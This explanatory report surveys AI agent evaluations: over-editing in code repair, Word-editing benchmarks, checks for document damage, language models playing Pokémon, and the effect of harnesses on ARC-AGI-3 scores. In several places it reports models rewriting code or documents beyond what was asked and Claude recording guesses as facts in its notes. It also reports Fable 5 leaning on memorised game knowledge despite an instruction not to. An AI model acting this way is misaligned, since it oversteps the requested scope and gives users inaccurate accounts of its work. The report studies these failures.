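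To measure over-editing, Zhu and colleagues took 400 short, working Python functions and put one or two small faults into each, such as < instead of <=. They therefore knew that the smallest repair was to undo the faults. Half of the functions needed only one token changed, and 92% needed at most two.

They compared programs by edit distance, the smallest number of tokens that one must insert, delete or replace to turn one program into another. Dividing it by the length of the longer program gives a normalised distance *d*. If *C* is the faulty function, *G* the correct original and *M* the model's repair, the excess edit distance is

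*E* = *d*(*M*, *C*) − *d*(*G*, *C*)

A model that only undoes the fault gets an excess of zero. The average excess was 0.195 across 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting, counting only repairs that passed the tests. The functions had 110 tokens on average, so this corresponds to about 21 unnecessary token changes in a typical function, if its length stays the same.

The measure matches human judgment well. Three developers compared 100 pairs of repairs without knowing which model had written them. When most of the developers found one repair easier to review, that repair had the lower excess 95% of the time. But a high excess does not always mean over-editing. In a separate check of 100 repairs with a high excess, 79 contained unnecessary changes, 17 were reasonable alternative repairs and four were unclear.

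The original prompt asked the model to "Fix and complete my function". Zhu and colleagues then repeated the test, adding only an instruction to keep as much of the original code as possible. The table gives results for models with reasoning turned on.

| Model | Tests passed | Excess | Tests passed, asked to preserve code | Excess, asked to preserve code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.2% | 0.075 | 93.0% | 0.059 |
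| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 0.145 | 87.7% | 0.077 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.3% | 0.299 | 83.3% | 0.159 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.3% | 0.265 | 77.0% | 0.218 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 0.395 | 81.0% | 0.226 |

A model can repair a function reliably without rewriting it. Claude Opus 4.7 passed more tests than GPT-5.5 with a quarter of the unnecessary editing. But newer models are not always more careful, since Claude Opus 4.6 made slightly smaller repairs than Opus 4.7.

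The extra clause lowered the excess for every model and setting. The average fell by a third, from 0.195 to 0.131, and the share of repairs that passed the tests rose by 2.3 points. Over-editing is therefore largely a failure of default behavior, since the same models make smaller changes when asked. The first prompt may have encouraged it, because a request to "complete" a function could reasonably imply that something is missing. But even with the clause, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 changed much more than Claude Opus 4.7 did without it.

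Of the 530 largest rewrites, those with an excess of at least 0.5, 64% added checks or fallbacks for unusual input, and 63% solved the problem from scratch instead of repairing the existing solution. About a third changed what the function returned or how it affected other data. Extra checks are often welcome in a new program. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the models treat a repair as a request for robust code and the existing function as suspect.

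Neither more reasoning nor a larger model reliably solved the problem. More reasoning made some models' repairs smaller and others' larger. In the Qwen2.5-Coder series, the excess rose from 0.108 for the 14-billion-parameter model to 0.127 for the 32-billion-parameter model.

Training worked better, but the results depended on the method. When Zhu and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model to imitate the smallest repairs, it passed the tests for 93% of functions with familiar kinds of fault but only 46% with unfamiliar ones, and its general coding ability fell sharply. When they used reinforcement learning instead, the model passed the tests for 78% of functions with unfamiliar faults, with an average excess of 0.05, and kept its general coding ability. A failed repair earned a reward of −0.2 and a successful one earned 0.1 minus its excess, so a successful repair with an excess above 0.3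 earned less than a failure. On real bugs in Java, which was not part of this training, the model made smaller changes than before and repaired about as many bugs, though still only 7% of them.

Real programming tasks usually require more than undoing a one-token fault, and it can then be unclear which changes are excessive. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) present a test whose standard is whether a project's maintainer would merge the change, meaning accept it into the program. Cognition, the coding company that created the test, lists scope discipline among the criteria, along with correctness, style and the quality of any new tests. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the agent receives a copy of a real project and one reported problem, and its solution must pass hidden tests and meet requirements written by maintainers.

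In October 2026, Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0, which tests the same thing. A model's overall score does not show how common over-editing is, because a solution can also fall short by being wrong or badly written.

### Word documents

A Microsoft Word file records structure as well as text, such as which lines are headings and which paragraphs form a numbered list. If an agent types "1." and "2." in front of two paragraphs, the result looks like a list, but the numbers won't update when the user adds an item. *WordEval* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore checked the properties that Word records, as well as whether certain other parts of the document had stayed the same.

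The test has 546 cases with a single edit, such as making a word bold, and 96 that combine several. One of the combined cases requires adding a chart below a heading and then adding labels to the chart. Eight agent systems and three people took the test.

| System | Single edits | Combined edits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 87.5% | 84.4% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 61.5% |
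| Kimi Code with Kimi K3 | 63.4% | 53.1% |
| OpenCode with Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57.9% | 49.0% |
| Mini Agent with MiniMax M3 | 47.3% | 29.2% |
| People (average of three) | 85.2% | 69.4% |

Claude Opus 5 did slightly better than the people on single edits and much better on combined ones. The combined cases contain 3.3 edits on average. If its failures had been independent, it would have succeeded on only about 64% of these cases, so the failures were probably concentrated in difficult commands that the combined cases use less often. Across all the systems, edits to tables and paragraphs succeeded over 80% of the time, and edits to pictures only 45%.

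Edits can also interfere with one another. Park and colleagues looked at cases that combined edits a system had passed individually. For the system with GLM-5.2, there were eight such cases where one edit affected the layout for the next, and it completed only two.

The system with Gemini 3.8 Flash failed in 42% of cases because it produced no document, which may reflect its harness as much as the model. Claude Opus 5 produced 59 documents that opened properly but failed a check. In most of them, it had made the requested edit but used a wrong setting or structure. Only five involved a change to the wrong target or one that nobody had requested. That small number is encouraging, but the checks covered only selected properties in documents made for the test, so they could have missed other damage.

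*WordInferBench* (Ding, Park and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can restore formatting in real Word files taken from the web. In each file, it resets the formatting of one object, such as a table, a picture or a page header, and leaves another object of the same type with its original formatting. The instructions take one of three forms: a list of every change to make, a request to match a particular object, or a request to work out the right formatting from the rest of the document.

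| System | Every change listed | Match a given object | Work it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.9% | 77.1% | 40.7% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 55.4% | 43.6% | 25.7% |
| Kimi CLI with Kimi K2.6 | 37.5% | 41.8% | 15.4% |
| People | 50.0% | 43.3% | 34.0% |

A task counts as a success only if every property is right. The people got 76.9% of the individual properties right, slightly more than Claude Opus 4.6, but often failed a task by overlooking one or two. Claude Opus 4.6 did best when it could copy the formatting of a given object, perhaps because a short program can do this without interpreting a long list of settings.

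Ding and colleagues checked separately whether the rest of the document had stayed the same. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to work out the formatting for itself, it left everything else intact 89.6% of the time. In some of the other cases, the text changed or the new formatting spread to unrelated objects.

The editing method caused some of the failures. A Word file is a compressed folder of text files, and some agents unpacked it, changed the text inside and repacked it instead of working through Word. A change that looked correct could then break a reference elsewhere, and Word would either fail to open the file or silently drop the change.

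### Finding the damage

Using another language model to check whether an edit has damaged a document is unreliable. When Laban and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to compare documents before and after a round trip, its ratings agreed only moderately with their detailed scores. General measures of text similarity did no better, and none of these methods explained more than a quarter of the variation in the scores.

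An ordinary program that marks every difference between two versions is much better for a local edit. The user can see at once that a footnote is missing or that a repair added 60 lines. Other software can reject a faulty edit automatically. *PatchWrite* keeps a change to an article only if the article still compiles, but an article that had lost a revision or a paragraph would often still compile. *RevGuard* ties each edit to the version of the file that the agent read, and states in advance what the agent may change and what must stay the same. One language model drafts these conditions and another reviews them before ordinary code produces the final version, so a condition that both models overlook may go unenforced.

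After a restructuring, a list of differences is of little use because nearly every line has moved, but the user can check quantities that should not have changed. If a ledger has been split into several files, they should together contain the same number of payments as the original and add up to the same total. Both checks are quick to do in a spreadsheet and would expose a missing payment or a single altered amount. They would not catch a wrong date or a payment in the wrong category, and frontier models mostly make mistakes like these, where the content is still there but wrong.

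## How models play Pokémon and where they got stuck

To finish a long video game, a model has to make tens of thousands of decisions, keep track of where it has been and detect when a plan isn't working. Since early 2025, language models have attempted this on public livestreams, mostly in the first Pokémon games.

Pokémon Red and Blue are nearly identical Game Boy games from 1996. The player walks around a fictional region, catches creatures called Pokémon and uses them to fight other people's Pokémon. The player has to earn a badge from each of eight gym leaders by beating them, then go through a cave called Victory Road and win a final series of battles. Mazes, locked doors and other puzzles block the way, and some require a particular item or move. The move Cut removes small trees, for example, and Strength pushes boulders.

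### Why a children's game became a test

David Hershey, who helps Anthropic's customers build agents, connected Claude to Pokémon Red in June 2024. In MLOps Community's interview *Claude Plays Pokémon* (2025), he explains that he wanted to learn how agents work by building one, and picked the project he would enjoy most. He also saw that most existing tests gave a model one prompt and marked one response, and that very few measured whether it could take in new information and keep making progress for hours. Ten hours of work are usually hard to mark, but in Pokémon each new badge is an obvious sign of progress.

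The game also suits a slow player. Fights are turn-based, and the game mostly waits until someone presses a button, so a model loses nothing by reasoning for a minute. Mistakes are seldom final. If all the player's Pokémon faint, the player returns to a Pokémon Center, where the Pokémon recover. But a person needs about 26 hours to finish the game.

Many viewers had played Pokémon as children and knew how hard each part was. Few people have that kind of feel for the questions in an ordinary benchmark. A reporter for The Information who found Claude stuck in Mt. Moon, an early cave, recalled getting stuck there himself when he was eight. After Claude had spent two days in one spot, 1,500 people were still watching.

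Memories of playing Pokémon can mislead people about what a model finds hard, because some of it is effortless for a child. Julian Togelius, who studies games and AI at New York University, says in NYU's *AI models compete in classic Pokémon game challenge* that a language model's first difficulty is working out what the pixels mean.

### One turn of Claude Plays Pokémon

The blog post *Claude Plays Pokemon* describes the harness as it was in early 2025. Each turn, usually called a step, went like this:

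1. The harness put together a prompt from its standing instructions, Claude's notes, a summary of earlier play and the most recent turns. The latest screenshot came with text read directly from the game's memory, such as the location "MT MOON B1F (5, 8)", the player's money and items, and the health of each Pokémon. An overlay marked the squares the character could walk on.
2. Claude wrote a short piece of reasoning. On meeting a wild Zubat, for example, it might decide to run away to save its strength.
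3. Claude called one of three tools. The first pressed buttons. The second, the navigator, took the coordinates of a square on the screen, found the shortest path and walked the character there. The third edited the notes.
4. The harness carried out the request and returned a new screenshot and new text.

Claude received only still pictures. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* points out that the model could not see the character walk or hear it bump into a tree. It had to work out what had happened by comparing the situation before and after.

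In the first three days of the public stream, Claude took 16,884 actions, or about one every 15 seconds. That history was far too long for its context window, so after every 30 actions Claude wrote a summary, and the harness replaced the old turns with it. Summaries of summaries lose detail, so Claude had to put anything it would need much later into its notes, which the harness included in every prompt. After each summary, a second model checked the notes for contradictions and outdated entries.

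Playing does not change the model's weights, so the notes are its only lasting record of the run. A mistake in them reappears in every prompt. Claude once noted that it was outside the Pokémon Center in Cerulean City when it was outside an ordinary house, and it learned this only when it tried to go in. *On getting unstuck*, an essay from May 2026, describes a common pattern in Claude's failures, in which it wrote down a guess and then acted as though it were a fact. It once announced that it had found the lift it was looking for when it had found some tables.

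Later models took much better notes. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) compares the notes of two models after 14,000 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still in the second town and had written 31 files, largely recording what characters had told it, including two near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon. Claude Opus 4.6 had three badges and ten files sorted into folders. One file listed lessons from its failures, such as trying every entrance to a maze of spinning tiles because different entrances lead to different places. Better notes probably helped Opus 4.6 get further, but it also had more to write about because it had seen more of the game.

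### From the first house to the final battle

Claude 3.0 Sonnet never left the house where the game starts, according to Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025). Claude 3.5 Sonnet left the house and wandered around in June 2024, and an upgraded version obtained its first Pokémon that October. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on February 24, 2025, won three badges in about 35,000 actions and 140 hours. Anthropic published this result with the model and started a new game on a public stream.

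The public runs went less smoothly. In the second, Claude spent 78 hours in Mt. Moon. In the third, it deliberately let all its Pokémon faint to get out of the cave. When it reappeared at a nearby Pokémon Center, it concluded it had made it through the cave and deleted its notes on Mt. Moon. Another promising run failed because Claude did not realise it had to talk to a character called Bill.

Gemini finished first, with more help. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed Pokémon Blue on May 2, 2025, after 813 hours, on a similar stream built by an independent developer. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) reproduces Google's account of the harness. The harness gave the model text from the game's memory, and a second instance of Gemini criticised its play every 25 turns. Two more instances acted as tools, one for finding routes and one for solving the boulder puzzles in Victory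 Road.

The developer added the boulder helper partway through the run. Because this change was aimed at a particular obstacle, the result did not count for the prediction market question *Will an LLM become a Pokèmon Master by the end of 2025?* A second run, with the same harness throughout, took 406.5 hours.

According to Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the developer removed the images in one part of the game and Gemini played about as well as before, so it was evidently relying on the text. The report also says that Gemini 2.5 Pro can read more than a million tokens, but once the context grew well beyond 100,000, it tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. Google calls this second observation anecdotal.

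OpenAI's models later played Pokémon with a harness that mapped the areas they had explored. A step is one turn of the model and can include many button presses, but TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* treats the number of steps as the distance the character walked.

| Finished | Model | Game | Help with seeing and navigating | Steps | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
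| May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Blue | Game data, route and boulder helpers | 106,505 | 813 |
| 2025 | o3 | Red | Game data, map of explored areas | 18,184 | – |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Red | Game data, map of explored areas | 6,470 | – |
| Late 2025 | GPT-5.1 | Crystal | Game data, map of explored areas | 9,454 | 108 |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Red | Game data, walkable squares marked | about 112,000 | – |
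| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | FireRed | None, only screenshots | – | about 50 |

Hershey kept Claude's harness comparatively simple. For most of 2025, new Claude models got no further in the story than Claude 3.7 Sonnet had, although the four from Claude Sonnet 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the same point faster.

Claude Opus 4.5 got further at the end of the year. It won all eight badges and was in Victory Road after 230,000 steps when Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and the game restarted. Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps, then stayed there for months. In May 2026, Opus 4.7 became the first Claude model to finish the game. Its step count is not strictly comparable with the earlier ones because a change to the harness let it press more buttons per step. Gemini had finished Blue about two months earlier with a harness similar to Claude's, though Gemini could also write its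 own programs to find routes.

*SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori et al., 2026) measured speed rather than completion. Models had to reach the first badge in Pokémon Blue, which takes the fastest human about 11 minutes of game time. Claude Opus 5 took about 44 minutes, GPT-5.6 Sol 79 and Grok 4.6 more than two hours. Kimi K3 did not reach the badge. The human record belongs to an expert who has optimised every movement, so Opus 5 may not be slow compared with an ordinary player.

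The second part of the experiment was harder for the models. Fujinuma and colleagues gave them a recording of Opus 5's button presses and 200 rounds to edit it and test the changes. The recording took about four times as long as the fastest human run, and so did every model's best version. The models could follow a working route but found almost no way to shorten it.

### Looking for the wrong thing

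Most of Claude's failures look alike from the outside because the character just walks in circles. The cause might be vision (it cannot make out an object on the screen), memory (it forgets what it has tried), spatial reasoning (it cannot work out a route) or strategy (it keeps pursuing a bad idea). Viewers could often tell which, because Claude's written reasoning appeared on the stream. But their evidence comes from one long run per model, the harness changed between runs, and no one repeated an obstacle under controlled conditions.

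Poor eyesight alone doesn't explain Opus 4.5's first serious delay. To enter the gym of Erika, the fourth leader, it had to cut down a tree, but it spent about 8,000 steps circling the building, testing walls and trying to cut through the roof. It once walked right past the tree while looking for an open path. A few minutes later, on the way back, it recognised the tree, although the picture had hardly changed, because Claude was no longer looking for a path.

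The opposite happened in the hideout of Team Rocket, the game's criminal gang, where Claude needed to find a lift. After hours of searching, it identified a grey wall as the lift. It also visited one spot dozens of times but hardly ever mentioned two arrow tiles to the left, which were the only way forward. It believed the lift was to the right. In both places, Claude's expectations seem to have influenced what it reported seeing.

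### Silph Co. and the item on the floor

Silph Co. is an office building with many floors and locked doors. The Card Key that opens them lies in an out-of-the-way part of the building. Opus 4.5 needed just over 50,000 steps to get through the building, compared with 29,000 for the whole game up to that point.

Poor strategy was probably the main problem, though sight also played a part. The harness put a small text label on objects like the Card Key to show that a character or an item was there, so Claude did not have to find them from the pixels alone. When Claude did notice the Card Key, it often treated it as an unimportant character. It also treated items on the ground as worthless and walked past them even when they were right beside its path. Claude ruled out the correct answer early on and spent weeks searching among the wrong ones.

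Claude's limited memory made the problem worse, because it couldn't keep track of such a large building and kept rechecking floors. It eventually picked up the key on a random visit, apparently without changing its mind about items. This let the run continue, but Claude had not really solved the problem.

Opus 4.7 mistook one of the doors in the same building for a conveyor belt, so it could not work out where to use the Card Key. This time the error was clearly visual, although a person would probably have realised that a conveyor belt made no sense there. Opus 4.7 gave up, did something else and solved the problem when it came back.

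Opus 4.7's greater readiness to give up helped in Silph Co. but wasted time elsewhere. It often left places it could have finished and then had to walk back. For example, it left a dark tunnel to get Flash, a move that lights up the cave for human players. It didn't need Flash, because the harness already marked the squares it could walk on.

### Cinnabar Mansion and its switches

In the mansion on Cinnabar Island, the player must find a Secret Key. Pressing a switch opens some barriers and closes others, many of them off the screen. Opus 4.5 took 112,000 steps there over several months, about as many as Opus 4.7 later needed for the entire game.

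Opus 4.5 never worked out how the switches affected the barriers. To do so, it had to record the position of the switches along with which barriers were open, because a note like "the eastern barrier is closed" becomes false the next time the model presses a switch. It kept writing down wrong conclusions and planning its next attempt around them. Viewers thought it eventually found the key by chance.

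The failure was therefore mostly one of memory and reasoning. Solving the mansion requires connecting a barrier with a switch pressed two rooms earlier. A player with poor eyesight could do this by recording the switches correctly, and better eyesight would not help a player who could not make the connection.

Opus 4.6's run supports this. It reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps, so the mansion must have taken fewer than that, yet it had much the same trouble as Opus 4.5 with the small floor switches in Victory Road. Better sight is therefore unlikely to explain its improvement in the mansion. Better notes and a greater ability to notice when it was repeating itself are more plausible reasons. Luck could also explain part of the difference, because each model played the mansion only once and the time a more or less random search takes can vary enormously.

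### The dispute over Victory Road

In Victory Road, the player has to solve a series of puzzles by pushing boulders onto floor switches. This requires the move Strength, which the player gets in exchange for a set of gold teeth found in the Safari Zone, a wildlife park earlier in the game. Opus 4.5 planned poorly and ignored the teeth on its first visit, but once it understood that it needed them, it used its notes to return to the park quickly.

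Claude Opus 4.6 found the switch in the first boulder puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every square it could reach. Each later puzzle had more possible squares, and Claude began to doubt that there was a switch.

Some observers concluded that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 could not see the switches, which are small circles in coarse pixel graphics. On this view, Claude could have reasoned its way through the puzzles with a better picture.

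Another viewer who had followed the stream closely disagreed, saying that Opus 4.6 did notice that the tile looked different. It usually decided the tile was an item or a decoration and moved on. Sometimes it suggested that the tile was a switch, but then pursued a ladder or some other possible path instead. A child who also didn't know what the switches looked like, but was looking for somewhere to push a boulder, would first try the one unusual tile on the floor. The child would also remember by then what items look like, and so would not mistake the switch for one.

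The second account seems more convincing. Claude's reasoning mentioned an odd-looking tile, so some information about it must have got through. According to the same viewer, Opus 4.6 once wrote down what the switch looked like and did better on the next puzzles, until it deleted the note while tidying its memory. A description would not have helped if the model had been unable to see the switch. Still, this is one person's recollection of a very long stream, and Claude may not have seen the tile reliably. Better vision might well have made it less likely to dismiss the tile as decoration. A direct test would be to describe the switch in Opus 4.6's prompt and see whether it then solved the puzzles, but nobody seems to have tried this.

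Hershey had added tools for enlarging part of the screen and saving screenshots, but Opus 4.7 could recognise the switches without zooming in, so its own vision had improved. It was also less likely to misread the screen as showing what it was looking for.

Even after Opus 4.7 could recognise the switches, it found the puzzles hard because it lacked spatial reasoning. In one puzzle, it had the switch in its notes and saved screenshots and knew that the switch was to the left of the boulder, but it still took nearly a day to realise that it should keep pushing left.

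Opus 4.7 may also have been lucky. Earlier Claude models had a Pokémon that knew Dig, a move that takes the player out of a cave, and they tended to use it when they were confused. In Victory Road, leaving the cave resets the boulders. None of the Pokémon on Opus 4.7's team could learn Dig, and it later threw away the item that teaches the move. Some viewers thought not having Dig saved the run. Another pointed out that Opus 4.7's notes on the boulder puzzles were good enough for it to solve them several times, so Dig would probably only have slowed it down.

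In *GameBoyWorlds* (2026), a set of short tasks in Game Boy games, the best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, completed 49.3% of the tasks on average. The models were fairly good at using menus, but beyond Pokémon, too, they often failed when they had to walk to a person or an object and interact with it. Gemini's failures often involved misjudging the character's position on the screen or acting at the wrong moment. The researchers used Claude Code to sort these failures into types and checked only some of its labels by hand.

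### When forecasters expected Claude to finish

In February 2025, Hershey doubted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would finish the game. He told The Information that even if it got through Mt. Moon, it would struggle in the Safari Zone, which the player has to cross in a limited number of steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet didn't finish, but it got stuck before reaching the Safari Zone. Opus 4.5 needed only about 8,000 steps for the Safari Zone, far fewer than for the building before it or the mansion after it.

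Other people were more optimistic. In March 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will Claude Plays Pokemon beat the first Pokémon game?* (2025) was July 13, 2025, with only a 4.9% probability that Claude would need until 2026. Only five people had made a forecast. By August the Metaculus estimate had moved past the end of the year, and Claude finished ten months after the March median.

The forecasts for 2026 were much more accurate. From February onwards, forecasters mostly expected Claude to finish in May or June. But their question was easier, because Claude had already reached Victory Road and they could see what was stopping it. In March 2025 it had won three badges, and nobody knew that the next four models would all stop at the same point.

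Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits a broader forecast from January 2026, which gave an 80% chance that by the end of the year an AI would play Pokémon, or a game of similar difficulty, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old, with no more help than Claude's harness provided. In August its author judged that AI had already done so. Opus 4.7 would be weak evidence for this, because it needed months of continuous play to finish Pokémon Red and few ten-year-olds would need that long. Fable 5 took 50 hours on FireRed, a remake of the same game, which is much closer to a child's time.

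This kind of forecast is difficult because the obstacles come in sequence. A model stuck on one puzzle never reaches the next, so its other abilities can improve for months without visible progress. A small improvement in the ability it lacks can then take it much further. Opus 4.7, for example, was only modestly better than Opus 4.6, but it could recognise a floor switch. Hershey had raised this possibility in the spring of 2025, when he told Engadget that a "tiny set of skills" might be enough for Claude to beat the game.

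## What a result in a game measures

The harness, the model's memory of the game and luck can all help an AI finish a game. People tend to credit the model, but a single finished game rarely shows how much each factor contributed.

### What the harness contributes

In September 2026, Jev, a system that is not a language model, finished Pokémon Red in under a week. Downing (2026) reports in *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* that Jev only had to pick from a list of choices, and that Claude Opus 5 helped it through dead ends. Its developer acknowledges the help. Mathiesen writes in *Jev Plays Pokémon Red* that Jev "only knew where to go next because it had a guide".

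When a system chooses its moves from a list, its success can be due largely to the list. If every option is sensible, even a system that chose at random would probably finish the game eventually. Jev beat a game that held up Claude for more than a year, but this does not make Jev the better player, because Claude had to come up with its own moves.

Help that is specific to a game, such as a guide, a map or a program for solving boulder puzzles, matters more than general help because it replaces a skill that the game would otherwise test. Notes and summaries are general help, and they do roughly what memory does for a person.

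Newer Gemini models need less of the first kind. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro relied on helpers for routes and boulder puzzles, whereas the Gemini model that finished Pokémon Blue in 2026 wrote its own programs to find routes. Running times would not show this change. In *The PokeAgent Challenge*, Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) cite 406 hours for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 173 for Gemini 3 Pro, but argue that such figures are not properly comparable while the games, harnesses and criteria all vary.

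Descriptions of a harness can also mislead. In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, Hu (2026) examined nine open-source harnesses for playing Pokémon. Only one gave the model only screenshots. Some were described as letting the model see "like a human" but gave it coordinates from the game's memory every turn, and in one the screenshot never reached the model.

### Reciting the plot of FireRed

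Anthropic announced in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed using only screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or extra game data. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has since finished it from vision alone.

Anthropic did not publish its harness, the number of attempts or the cost, so Hu built a harness to fit the description. On each turn, Fable 5 received one screenshot and its own notes. It could press buttons or rewrite the notes, and every 20 turns it condensed the history into a summary. The game, a Chinese fan translation, kept running while the model reasoned. Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40. Hu stopped the run at 2,000 turns, so the result supports Anthropic's claim only for the start of the game.

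Hu then read the model's reasoning and notes. The prompt included an instruction not to rely on what it remembered of Pokémon games. At turn 78, Fable 5 wrote that it should get Oak's Parcel from the shop in Viridian City and take it back to Professor Oak, but it did not receive the parcel until turn 219. It also wrote that its rival would choose Charmander, which he did on the next turn. Later it recognised a minor opponent by his opening line and tried to recall which Pokémon he had.

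A model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong, but the note about the parcel is strong evidence that the model already knew something about the game, because that name could not have come from the screen. Guides to FireRed and the games it is based on are common online. "Vision-only" therefore describes only what the model received during the game.

Memory can't be the whole explanation, however, because earlier Claude models had presumably read many of the same guides and still spent months in one building or cave. Fable 5 must also have been better at recalling the guides, matching them to the screen or moving around.

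Hu also gave Fable 5 a Chinese version of Pokémon Crystal, which is set mostly in a different region from FireRed. In 763 turns, it failed three times to get past Route 29, near the start. In FireRed it had delivered the parcel by turn 278. Hu concludes that the model plays well where it remembers the game in detail. That may be right, but in Crystal the model knew which town to go to and that it could jump down ledges but not climb them. It could not find the way through, perhaps because it lacked a detailed memory of the map, or perhaps because Route 29 is harder to cross. A version of FireRed with a rearranged map would be a better test, since memory would then mislead the model, and Hu plans to try one.

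### Luck, steps and cost

Hu made only one run of FireRed, and most of the well-known Pokémon results are also single runs. Luck can make a large difference even when nothing else changes. When Karten and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play the start of Pokémon Emerald several times with the same harness, the fastest run took 6 hours 25 minutes and the slowest took 20 hours 45 minutes.

Successes also get more publicity than failures. A model that finishes a game in 20% of its attempts has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of finishing at least once in ten attempts. If a company reports the success but not the number of attempts, readers can't tell this model from one that finishes every time.

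Counting steps instead of hours does not make results comparable, because models do different amounts in a step. In Hu's harness, Fable 5 pressed 3.3 buttons per call on average, while a smaller Qwen model pressed one button in 60% of its calls. The ranking can also depend on whether steps or time is measured. In a competition that Karten and colleagues ran, the team that reached the first badge in the fewest steps, 649, came fifth by time, and the fastest team took 1,608 steps.

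Cost matters when judging whether a model could replace a person. Hu's run cost about four cents per turn, and he estimates that a full game would cost a few thousand dollars. His estimate is little more than a guess, because it assumes that the model would keep the same pace through the mazes that delayed earlier models.

### The same harness for every model

Karten and colleagues ran the PokéAgent Challenge in 2025 to make Pokémon results comparable. They describe each system by the information it receives, its tools, its memory, the feedback it gets and any training on the game. They also released a standard harness so that anyone can compare models under the same conditions.

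In one half of the competition, systems had to reach the first badge in Pokémon Emerald as fast as possible, and the game kept running while they reasoned. They received screenshots and basic facts about their Pokémon, such as health, but not the state of puzzles or the position of items. The standard harness adds a route finder, a way to look up knowledge, and helper agents for battles and gym puzzles.

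| Player | Time to the first badge |
|---|---|
| Fastest person | 18 minutes |
| Competition winner, a trained network | 40 minutes |
| Average person | 1 hour 22 minutes |
| Best entry that relied on a language model throughout | 1 hour 29 minutes |
| Gemini 3 Flash, standard harness | about 2 hours 24 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard harness | 6 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours 45 minutes |

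The winning team used a language model only for preparation. The model divided the route into subgoals and wrote a script for each. The team then trained a small network to imitate the scripts and improve on them. The network could act much faster than a language model, which matters in a real-time game.

Models have read plenty about Pokémon, but they have not practised turning that knowledge into thousands of decisions in a row. Karten and colleagues reported in March 2026 that models made essentially no progress without a harness. General coding harnesses such as Claude Code did not work well either, because the models lost track of where they were in the story. A time with the standard harness therefore shows how well a model plays a familiar game with a lot of specialised help. Three months after the report, Fable 5 finished FireRed with far less help.

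In the other half of the competition, two players battled without seeing each other's full teams. Specialist programs took all 16 places in the finals. Thirteen of them built on networks that the organisers had trained, and the other three were also trained or search-based. The result partly reflects the head start that the organisers' strong networks gave entrants, but none of the finalists relied on a language model's reasoning.

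### Puzzle games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 uses new games to avoid testing memorised knowledge. The model receives a 64×64 grid of coloured squares and a list of legal actions, and it has to work out the rules and the goal by trying actions. *Schema* (2026) describes a public set of 25 games, a set of 55 for official scores, and another set of 55 for a competition.

The ARC-AGI-3 score compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with a human baseline. The penalty for extra actions is quadratic, so a model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets about a quarter of the credit. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, bases the comparison on people's first attempts. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the baseline is the median among the people who completed the level.

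A score of 100% is better than an average person would get, because people who failed a level do not affect its baseline and those who completed it slowly lose credit. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

No other test has shown the effect of the harness so clearly.

| Model | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Public | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Keeps reasoning, condenses history | Public | 38.3% |
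| GPT-5.6 Sol | Schema | Public | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Official | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Official | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Keeps reasoning, condenses history | Official | 99.9% |

The standard harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise a long history, the score nearly tripled and the model wrote about a sixth as much.

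Schema, the harness in Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, goes further by having models write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what had happened, and use it to plan. Part of the high score comes from rerunning GPT-5.6 Sol with more reasoning on games where it scored below 80 and keeping the better result.

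TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widespread comparison of GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because only the first figure comes from a harness that keeps the reasoning. With the standard harness, Sol scores 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

But TNW's headline overstates the harness's contribution. Keeping a model's reasoning gives it no information about the game, and human testers could also remember their earlier reasoning. The 99.9% result therefore seems the better measure of what Astra can do, while the standard harness is better for comparing models on equal terms. Schema is harder to judge because it contains no solutions but prescribes a method that suits this kind of puzzle.

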